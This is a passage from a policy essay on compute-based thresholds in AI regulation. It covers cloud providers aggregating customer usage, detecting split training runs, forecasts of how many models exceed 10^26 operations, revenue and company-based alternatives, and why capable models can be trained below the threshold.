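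By most estimates, training GPT-4 took more than 10^25 operations. If European law covered every model trained on the output of a model above that threshold, the six people who trained Orca on GPT-4's output would have been in the same class as OpenAI. A regulator might have good reasons to want that, but defenders of the rule could no longer say it applied only to firms able to pay for a frontier training run.

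Counting computation at the time of use would raise a different privacy problem. A model trained with 10^24 operations might fall above or below the threshold depending on how much computation people used to run it, so someone would have to measure how people use finished models. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that this would be difficult to monitor, since hundreds of models exceed 10^23 operations.

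### Adding up by customer

A cloud company has a more basic difficulty in applying any of these rules, because its bills don't show which models a customer trained. Consider a research organisation that rents chips for 1,000 unrelated projects, such as studies of protein shapes or medieval handwriting. Each project trains one model with 10^23 operations, which takes about 32 H100s 90 days. The organisation has used 10^26 operations altogether, but each model used only a thousandth of the training compute that the threshold was meant to catch.

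SB 53 wouldn't treat an organisation as a frontier developer if it spread a frontier run's worth of compute across many smaller models, because the law adds up compute separately for each model. A cloud provider that added up the organisation's chip-hours would get the same total as for a single frontier run. A smaller cloud company that leases chips in bulk and rents them out to hundreds of startups would look much the same to the provider.

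The total also depends on the period it covers. With no time limit, even a medium-sized customer that keeps its chips busy will eventually reach 10^26 operations. A limit of a year or two would exclude many of these customers, but not a busy research organisation or a reseller.

Heim and Egan (2023) acknowledge this problem in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, and write that a customer's total can serve only as a first filter. A provider could then look at the type of cluster, how much data enters and leaves it, and how heavily its chips communicate with one another. These signs help to distinguish a large training run from a chatbot service without revealing code or data. But they concern individual jobs, so the provider has to look more closely at the research organisation to establish that it isn't a frontier developer.

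European counting rules widen the gap between the compute a customer pays for and the compute that legally counts toward its training total. The customer also pays for reward models, safety tests and abandoned experiments, which the European Commission leaves out, and only the customer can say how much to subtract for them.

Adding up usage by customer also requires deciding who counts as the customer. Under the American chip rule of November 2026, ownership matters as well as the company that signs the contract. As Morrison Foerster explain, the rule also applies to customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or certain other places. If a compute threshold combined the usage of affiliated companies, providers would have to trace the ownership of customers everywhere, including many whose own usage was modest.

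### Split runs and the search for them

Some bank customers split a large cash deposit into several smaller ones to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule. This is called structuring, and American law makes it a crime in itself. Banks must also add together a customer's cash transactions on the same day and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, so they monitor many customers who never reach $10,000.

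Compute structuring means dividing a training run among separate jobs, accounts or providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. If a law counts compute by model and the same developer does all the parts, the developer must still add them up and is in breach if it doesn't report. Structuring is mainly a problem for a government that relies on providers to discover what a developer has hidden.

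Somebody can recognise a divided training run only by noticing its parts. As the parts get smaller, a larger number of honest customers do work of the same size. The table uses the rental prices assumed earlier and the counts of known models that Pistillo and Villalobos took from a public database in December 2024.

| Equal parts of a 10^26 run | Size of each part | Rental cost of each part | Known training at or above that size, end of 2024 |
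|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | $140 million | None |
| 10 | 10^25 | $14 million | Fewer than 20 organisations |
| 100 | 10^24 | $1.4 million | Fewer than 40 organisations |
| 1,000 | 10^23 | $140,000 | Hundreds of models |

These numbers are two years old and cover only training that outsiders knew about. They also leave out customers who run finished models or large simulations, which can take as much compute as training.

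The most detailed proposal for finding split runs comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. Each company would record the hardware a customer requests, how long the customer uses it, the network speed between machines, the data going in and out, and the energy used. Each would also know who its customers are and share information about their sufficiently large jobs with the other companies or a central body, identifying them by code numbers instead of legal names.

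Under this method, the provider first sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training", based on their total operations, their speed and the bandwidth between machines. It then checks whether a customer's jobs in the first two groups could together amount to a frontier run. It adds together jobs that run one after another, but adds jobs that run at the same time only if they exchange a lot of data.

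Seferis and Fist suggest a first-stage limit of 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26, because the provider has to notice jobs that matter only when added together. A monitoring scheme that its defenders could describe as applying above 10^26 would therefore start sorting customers at a hundredth of that. It could start even lower, because a job counts as "potentially training" if it exceeds any one of the three limits. The bandwidth limit corresponds to the best current connections between chips, and many small training jobs on modern AI clusters might exceed it.

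The speed limit matters more, because in the second stage a customer qualifies for inspection by exceeding either the total or the speed. Seferis and Fist want the speed limit low enough that a frontier run below it would take at least three to four years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10^26 operations, the limit could be at most about 10^18 operations per second, the peak speed of about 1,000 H100s. As the procedure stands, a company that rented 1,100 H100s for one day would qualify for inspection after spending about $53,000 and performing at most 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the legal threshold.

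If the research organisation ran its 1,000 projects side by side without exchanging data, the method would count them separately. If it ran them one after another on the same cluster, the method would add them up, whether or not each run built on the one before.

Seferis and Fist deliberately err towards false alarms, since missing a dangerous model could be very harmful. They think false alarms do little harm because only a few companies can finance frontier training. But any customer who exceeds one of the limits risks a false alarm, and far more companies can afford 1,100 chips for a day than 32,000 for three months.

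They tested the method by argument, listing ways to split or disguise a run and reasoning that the method would catch each one. For instance, a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't reduce the arithmetic the training needs. They conclude that detection is probably feasible, unless training methods change so much that the parts of a split run no longer show signs of working together. They ran no experiment and used no provider's records, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't resemble frontier training. So nobody knows how many innocent customers the method would flag or how many split runs it would miss.

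The scheme's hardest requirement may be linking accounts. The second stage starts from a customer's identity, so it can combine two accounts only if the provider knows they belong to the same organisation. Seferis and Fist say that cloud companies already keep names, billing addresses, IP addresses and device identifiers. But companies told the Commerce Department that many providers collect much less. Linking accounts reliably would require identity checks on every customer whose jobs pass the first stage, and probably on those customers' owners too.

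Aggregation conflicts with the argument that a threshold confines surveillance to frontier developers, mainly because it can bring in small customers. A provider that adds up only what each large account uses can leave small customers alone, but a developer can then split a run across accounts that look small. To recognise the parts reliably, the provider has to know who is behind many accounts that really are small. Closing this gap more thoroughly therefore weakens a government's claim that customers below the threshold go unobserved.

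### Monitoring use below the threshold

Heim and Egan accept part of this conclusion. Besides identity checks above 10^26 operations, they recommend that the Commerce Department monitor compute use below the threshold. Every six months, American cloud companies would report to the department how much compute they had contracted to customers in each region. A sharp rise in small-scale use by Chinese customers might be a sign of structuring, or of Chinese firms sending minor work abroad to free their own chips for training.

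The proposal covers only advanced AI chips subject to export controls, so it would exclude most ordinary cloud use. Regional totals are also far less intrusive than customer records, except in a small country with one large AI laboratory, where the national total would roughly reveal that laboratory's usage.

Regional totals are a weak way to find a split run. Suppose customers in a region rent 50,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. In six months, those chips perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. A hidden run of 10^26 would raise that total by a third, which officials would probably notice. In a region with a million such chips, the same run would add less than 2 percent. Even if officials noticed a rise, they couldn't tell from the total whether one developer or a thousand new customers had caused it. They would have to ask the providers for their customers' names.

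Heim and Egan also want cloud companies to share information about customers who are approaching the threshold. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies compare lists and learn only which entries appear on both. Amazon and Google, for example, could learn that a customer near the threshold at one company was also using a lot of compute at the other.

This would greatly reduce what companies reveal to one another and might ease concerns about competitors sharing customer data. But companies can match a customer across two lists only if both recorded the same identity, so each has to verify its customers beforehand. Because a customer who splits a run may not be near the threshold at any one company, the lists would also have to include many customers well below it. Encryption can keep their names from other companies, but their own provider still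 has to collect and keep the information.

Another way to spare small customers is to monitor only very large clusters. Frontier training has so far needed tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them. A high minimum cluster size would exempt almost every university and startup from monitoring, and would also exempt the research organisation if it ran its projects on small groups of chips.

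Executive Order 14110 set such a minimum too high to catch slower frontier runs. Its default rule for cloud reports covered only clusters equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, which can finish a run of 10^26 operations in a month. A developer that spread the same training over 90 days could use a third as many chips and fall outside the rule without splitting or hiding anything. Covering every frontier run that takes up to three years would require lowering the minimum to something like the 1,000 chips in Seferis and Fist's method, and many more customers rent clusters of that size.

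A minimum in between is probably the best compromise for provider reporting. If the minimum were 10,000 H100s, for instance, a run of 10^26 operations on a single cluster of that size would take about 290 days. Providers would monitor few small organisations, but they would miss slower runs and might miss runs divided among smaller clusters.

Regulators can also look for hidden training without examining customers' accounts. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and investigations of models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers declare. They also discuss a register of large clusters and their owners. These methods can help expose a split run because it still needs many employees, who may report it, and eventually produces a model, which regulators can investigate. They work poorly when a developer keeps its model secret, and an unusually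 good model may come from better training methods rather than undeclared compute.

Erben and colleagues also consider provider checks, but they think it is unclear whether the EU AI Act gives regulators the authority to obtain data from cloud companies or to require customer checks. They also expect cloud companies to resist anything that could compromise their clients' confidentiality.

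## Why a fixed threshold covers more developers each year

Even with good rules for adding up a model's training compute, a fixed threshold won't stay at the frontier. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 set a cutoff of 10^26 operations, about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, then the largest known model. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that outside estimates put above 10^26. The largest known data centre now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of statistics from the research institute Epoch AI. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two days.

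Heim and Koessler distinguish three places to set a threshold: above, at or below the frontier. A threshold above the frontier covers no existing model and serves only to give a government early warning of the next generation. At the frontier it covers a few leading developers, and below the frontier it also covers the firms catching up with them. If training runs keep growing, a fixed threshold moves from the first position to the last without any change in the law. Premise 2, that almost nobody except a few large firms trains above the threshold, holds until the frontier moves well past it.

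The compute used in frontier training runs is growing much faster than the price of compute is falling. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be a tenth the size of the largest run in 17 months. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by only 49 percent a year since 2023. If chip rental prices fall at the corresponding rate, the cost of a run of 10^26 operations will drop from $140 million to about $42 million in three years, and to $14 million in nearly six. A 10^26 threshold will therefore stop marking the frontier long before a university can afford to cross it. Until then, most of the firms that cross it will be ones that have decided to spend much more on AI.

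### A forecast to 2028

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed various training-compute thresholds. They began with the total compute used for AI of every kind. They estimated that it grew 6.3-fold a year based on past data, and 3.4-fold based on a more detailed projection of chip supply. They gave the projection three times as much weight and arrived at about 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would use 40 percent of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to running finished models.

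Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, most of each year's compute went into the largest few. In 2023, for example, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for 90 percent of the total. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest run would usually take between 5 and 50 percent of a year's training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median result, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

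| Models released by the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

When the forecast was published in April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 and two exceeded 10^26, the American threshold. The forecast implies that the number above the American threshold will grow about fortyfold in less than four years. The totals are cumulative, so they include models that developers will have retired by then, but the yearly additions grow too. The differences between successive yearly medians are about 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026 and 34 in 2028.

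Kumar and Manning tested their method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the method's 90 percent interval. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had used data from the same years to build the method.

Their medians are also more likely to be too low than too high for a given amount of compute, because the data came from Epoch AI's database of "notable" models, which leaves out many obscure ones. This matters less near the frontier, where nearly every model is expensive or popular enough to be included. In other respects, the medians overstate how many models a regulator would have to deal with, because some will be Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe or the United States, and the EU AI Act may not treat every image or video generator as a general-purpose model.

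The growth rate is the assumption I would — 

with twenty months of hindsight — question first. The lower of its two sources combined growth of 2.25-fold a year in the stock of suitable chips with growth of 1.5-fold a year in the share of that stock used for AI. A share can't keep growing like that, since four years of it would multiply the share by five. Epoch AI now finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sustained for four years, that multiplies the total by 39, while growth of 4.1-fold multiplies it by more than 280. If chip sales are the better guide, the numbers for 2028 are too high.

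Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a different method. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then estimated how many models would be close to that size. It forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

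### What outsiders can count

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. In mid-2025 it had 33 entries. Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, were above the American threshold. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25, but Epoch couldn't rule out that they had reached it.

Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, so many entries are estimates. For some language models, Epoch estimates compute from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, and an error of that size could put the model above 10^26. The margins are wider across the whole database, where Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes "confident" figures as accurate within a factor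 of three and "speculative" ones within a factor of thirty.

Later counts stayed low. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26, and *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer on SB 53, counted three that met that law's thresholds. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of the year was seven, and the low end of their interval was three.

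The public record for 2026 fits the forecasts even less well. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok-3, it would have reached about 6 × 10^27 by then. Anthropic also disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests this is because developers have been spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods, and because Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

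Companies may also have started larger runs that nobody outside them knows about. SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts a large enough run, whether or not it releases the model, but public lists and both forecasts include only models that developers have announced. A legislature that wants to know how many models its threshold covers would have to ask the developers.

If single training runs are no longer growing as fast, 10^26 will stay near the frontier for longer than the forecasts imply. That supports premise 2, but the growth has slowed because developers need less compute for a given capability, which weakens premise 3.

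### From models to firms

Surveillance affects people and organisations, so a threshold's reach is better measured by the number of firms it covers than by the number of models. If one company releases ten models above the line, the government learns more about that company, but nobody else comes under observation. The CJEU's requirement to limit the public affected in practice concerns the number of firms. The number of models matters more for the regulator's workload and for how much each firm has to reveal.

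The 33 models on Epoch's list came from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The average number of models per developer gives a rough estimate of how many developers the forecast implies. At the overall average of just under three, the median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 would come from about 29 developers. At the top three developers' average of just over six, it would come from about 13. Applying both averages to the whole interval of 45 to 148 models gives a range of 7 to 54 developers.

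The lower half of that range seems likelier to me than the upper half, 

because the totals are cumulative and the same firms will keep adding to them. Ownership of chips is also becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, although several of them rent much of it out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks five of the world's top frontier developers, which is a reasonable floor. On the other side, Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scales.

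A class of 13 to 29 firms would still be small, but it would be larger than the "handful" that defenders of thresholds usually describe, and some of the firms would be several years behind the leaders. This hardly matters for duties on developers, which are ordinary regulation.

Provider reporting is more sensitive to growth. On Kumar and Manning's assumptions, for every operation used to train a released model, another 1.5 to 2.3 go into experiments and running finished models. All of these operations add to a customer's chip-hours, so as AI use grows, providers will flag more companies that only run chatbots.

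### Letting the threshold rise with the frontier

The most direct remedy is a frontier-connected threshold, which rises as training runs grow. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator looks up the largest model to date and covers any model trained over the next three months that is at least a tenth of its size. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with intervals from 6 to 35. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest model's size lowers the forecast to 6 to 8 a year.

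These are new models per year, so the fair comparison is with the 34 or so new models above 10^26 in 2028, not the cumulative total of 81. The number is also stable partly because Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep spreading compute over model sizes in the same proportions relative to the largest run. Under that assumption, more compute makes all the models bigger together, and the number near the top barely changes. The historical counts vary more: 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. In Epoch's aggressive scenario, where many developers keep up with the leader, more than 50 models a year would be near the frontier by 2030.

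A moving threshold is harder to plan around. Before Grok-3, the largest model on Epoch's list was Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest model's training compute would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about nine times higher. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been covered in January 2025 and exempt a few months later.

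This uncertainty is fairly harmless to developers, because the largest run to date can only grow. When a rival trains a bigger model, the threshold rises, which may release a firm from its duties but can't subject it to new ones. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for the regulator, which may lose sight of a model it had planned to examine. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which the leading developer may regard as a trade secret. Publishing the threshold would reveal that size, since anyone could multiply the threshold by ten. If the leading developer understated its run, it would keep the threshold low and its competitors under supervision.

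A regulator could avoid most of the confusion by publishing a fixed threshold once a year. Developers would know the threshold before starting nearly any run, and even with training compute growing fivefold a year, it would lag by no more than a factor of five before the next update. California has the beginnings of such a system. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes the yearly review required by law, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The department must recommend definitions under which "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This resembles a frontier-connected threshold, although the department only makes recommendations.

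The more serious objection is that raising the threshold exempts models that are still dangerous. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so after a rival trains one with twenty times the compute. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. There is some case for relative position, because by the time a model has fallen well behind, researchers have studied others like it and defenders have better tools. Heim and Koessler count society's ability to cope with attacks among the reasons to move a threshold. But that is a reason to raise the threshold after checking that the older models have proved manageable, and an automatic rule would raise it regardless.

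### Adding a revenue condition

A legislature can also keep the compute threshold fixed and exempt firms whose revenue is below a set amount. Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a revenue condition of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September the figure had risen to $500 million.

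Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and publish a short notice with each new model, giving details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They don't have to publish a safety framework or send the state any summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

Applying a revenue condition intrudes less on privacy because a company's accountants already know its revenue and nobody has to examine computing records. The condition is also good at excluding developers behind the frontier, which a fixed compute threshold gradually brings in.

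The revenue test is weak because revenue has little to do with danger. A startup that has raised $1 billion and sells nothing could pay for seven runs of 10^26 operations at the prices assumed earlier without taking on the heavier duties. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales rise sharply stays exempt until January. California's legislators acknowledge in their findings, as reproduced by AGORA, that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

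The rule on affiliates may narrow the gap. Steptoe's law firm alert *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors, so a tiny developer with a very large backer might be covered. Coverage would then depend on who funded the developer, which is a poor guide to whether its models are dangerous. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports another concern, that firms will stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid the revenue line.

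A fixed revenue threshold would also cover more developers as AI revenue grows. That revenue had recently been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch's 2025 forecast. At that pace, a developer with $50 million in sales would pass $500 million in just over two years.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Company-based regulation selects companies by features such as their research spending, rather than by whether they have a particular model, and supervises their AI development as a whole. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists training compute of 10^26 alongside company features that include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending, and more than 500 employees working on AI. A separate condition concerns the capability of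 the systems the company develops or controls.

Measuring research spending suits an industry in which a developer's largest single run is no longer a good measure of its work. A company that spends billions on experiments and trains ten models of 9 × 10^25 operations each is clearly a frontier developer, yet none of its models crosses the compute threshold. The legislature could identify it immediately by its research spending. It would also avoid most disputes about which computations belong to which model, and the company would gain nothing by splitting a run into parts.

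The set of firms above a spending or valuation threshold would probably change less than the set of models above a compute threshold, though both kinds of threshold need updating. Spending and valuation thresholds can also cover companies with no frontier models. A large retailer, for example, might spend $500 million a year on AI to recommend products and plan deliveries. The rule therefore needs some test of what a company builds, and training compute is one of the simpler options.

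Supervising a whole company also means learning more about it. A company-based law could reach all of a developer's research, including the smaller projects that a model-based law leaves alone, and everyone who works on that research.

Company-based criteria are better for cloud companies' customers, however. Officials can identify large AI developers from financial accounts, funding announcements and tax filings, so cloud providers don't have to measure their other customers' computing use. The method fails only when a developer hides its spending as well as its training.

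California's government is considering applying some duties much more widely. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies. Nobody could defend such standards on the grounds that they cover few firms.

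## Why dangerous capabilities can appear below the threshold

Whatever method a legislature uses to keep the number of covered firms small, it has to cover the right ones. Premise 3 of the targeting argument holds that models trained above the threshold are the ones that pose the risk. If smaller training runs also produce dangerous models, a threshold can limit coverage to a few firms and still miss those models.

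The CJEU tolerates gaps at the suitability step, so a threshold would probably pass if it missed an occasional dangerous model, but it would be very hard to defend if it missed most of them, however few people it affected.

### Why compute is a sign of capability at all

The case for premise 3 starts with scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and comparing them. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For a given model design and training method, loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows:

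loss ≈ floor + a / (training compute)^b

Researchers fit the constants a and b to experimental results. The floor is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent b is small, so each improvement takes far more compute than the last. The curve is regular enough that a developer can train several small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one.

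Heim and Koessler base their argument for thresholds on this curve, because a model with a lower loss is usually better at practical tasks such as writing code. But loss predicts practical ability much less reliably than compute predicts loss. Nobody can tell from a model's loss whether it can find flaws in banking software.

The curve also holds only while the design and training method stay the same. When developers find better methods, the whole curve shifts and the same loss takes less compute, but a statutory threshold of 10^26 operations stays fixed.

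### How a smaller run can match a larger one

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses such improvements as a multiplier. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, its efficiency gain is three, and

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If training methods become three times as efficient after the law passes, a developer who uses 4 × 10^25 operations gets what would previously have taken 1.2 × 10^26, but only 4 × 10^25 count under the law. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, a model from 2020, yet it does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Better data probably explains much of the progress. Developers now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on specialised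 material.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between training compute and capability. California's SB 53 includes it in the compute total, but an operation of reinforcement learning may improve a particular skill much more than an operation of pre-training, and pre-training scaling laws don't predict how much. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They still wanted regulators to count only pre-training, partly because the scaling laws describe only that stage.

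The effect shows up in test results. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many tests of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI reports that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

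Measuring loss directly wouldn't solve the problem. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use loss, among other measurements, to agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would not capture gains from reinforcement learning, which is one of the main sources of recent progress.

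Developers and users can also add capability after training by using more computation to answer each question, and none of this counts towards a training threshold. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens on a hard question, and a user can often pay for more. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that laws on frontier AI largely assume that progress comes from larger pre-training runs, just as the major companies were turning to computation after training instead. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, is somewhat reassured that if a dangerous result takes an enormous amount of computation, only a large cluster can produce it, and a government may already be monitoring such clusters. But this safeguard would again require monitoring how people use finished models.

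Distillation can produce even larger savings. In an early demonstration, a model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and needed only 3 percent of the compute. If a developer could do the same with a model trained on 10^26 operations, the student would need 3 × 10^24. Today's largest models may not compress as well as BERT, which is small by current standards, but smaller savings could still bring a student below the threshold.

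Specialised models may never come near the threshold. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences can be among the best of its kind with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a leading language model. Executive Order 14110 therefore set its cutoff for biological models at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general cutoff. The three state laws set no separate threshold for biological models, and the EU's 10^25 applies only to general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler would leave risky low-compute models partly to laws outside general AI regulation.

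That may be the right division of labour, but it means the targeting argument doesn't apply to one of the most frightening risks, because a threshold low enough to cover biological models would also cover university laboratories.

### The early critics and the first-filter reply

Critics made several of these points before any known model had exceeded 10^26 operations. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the AI developer Cohere, drew on a longer essay by Sara Hooker, who led the company's research lab at the time. Hooker argued that compute is an unreliable guide to risk and that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete.

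Cohere argues that compute does not determine a model's capability, because data, methods and model design matter too. Even among equally capable models, the risk can differ depending on what was in the training data, how the developer made the model safer, and where people use it. The primer warns that regulators may focus on a few very large models and neglect harm from the models people already use.

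Its main evidence is a set of small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute, because Meta trained its small model on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the formula of six operations per parameter per token, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations, still only about a fifth of Falcon's roughly 4 × 10^24. It came out seven months after Falcon.

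Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had raised relevant problems but misjudged what thresholds are for. They expected better methods to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, giving regulators time to adjust the threshold or add other tests. Two years later, Hooker seems to have been closer to right about how fast that link would weaken, though Heim and Koessler's argument about the purpose of thresholds still stands.

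California commissioned its own review after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, concluded that thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone". They gave five reasons:

- Models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need vastly different amounts of compute.
- Better methods may force regulators to update the figure very often.
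- Compute says little about how developers distribute a model and how many people come to depend on it.
- Developers are moving computation from training to use.
- Distillation and synthetic data make the accounting complicated.

SB 53, which the state enacted three months later, bases its heavier duties on revenue as well as compute. A developer has to meet both conditions, so the revenue test can exempt developers from those duties but can't bring in a dangerous model that the compute test missed. Bommasani and colleagues had also advised against relying on ordinary measures of company size, since small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential models.

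The EU AI Act has other criteria that can catch models its compute threshold misses. The Commission may designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or having at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical criteria miss. This works reasonably well for models on the market, but much less well for a model that a developer keeps to itself, because nobody outside the firm can test it or count its users.

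Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is best used as an easy-to-apply first filter, as do Bommasani and colleagues. Defenders of thresholds often reply to critics that a first filter need not be exact. This reply defends a rough threshold better than a high one, because later tests can clear harmless models above the cutoff, but nobody tests the dangerous models below it.

### What Anthropic disclosed

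The best recent evidence of how much a high threshold misses comes from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, also gives McCandlish's explanation that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms as well as more compute, which makes compute a poorer measure of frontier progress than outsiders had assumed. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. He wants regulation to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

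McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, outside the regulations.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor, wrote in a note quoted on Simon Willison's blog in 2025 that Anthropic had told him Claude Sonnet 3.7 wouldn't count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Some may have been, but according to McCandlish, most of the next year's releases still fell below the threshold.

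Anthropic did not publish a total for each model or say which models were below the threshold. In a reply to backslashN on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it, Opus 5.0 possibly was too, and Opus 5.5 was probably above it. Nesov had earlier estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, which would be at least three times too high if the new guess is right.

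Whether a model falls below the threshold also depends on how its compute is counted. Anthropic has not explained whether its totals include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the European guidelines count and SB 53 doesn't mention. Estimates from chip-hours are also ambiguous, because chips can perform about twice as many operations per second with shorter, 8-bit numbers.

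Distillation could change what the disclosure means more than either of these. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos model. Under the European guidelines, the compute used to train Mythos would not count towards Opus 4.8's total. If Nesov is right, Opus 4.8 would show that a developer can follow a very large run with a model of similar strength trained using much less compute, but not that the developer could have skipped the large run.

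The disclosure also concerns general capability, whereas premise 3 is about danger. A model can advance the frontier in accounting or translation without becoming more useful to a terrorist. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures, so other developers may still need more than 10^26 operations for the same result.

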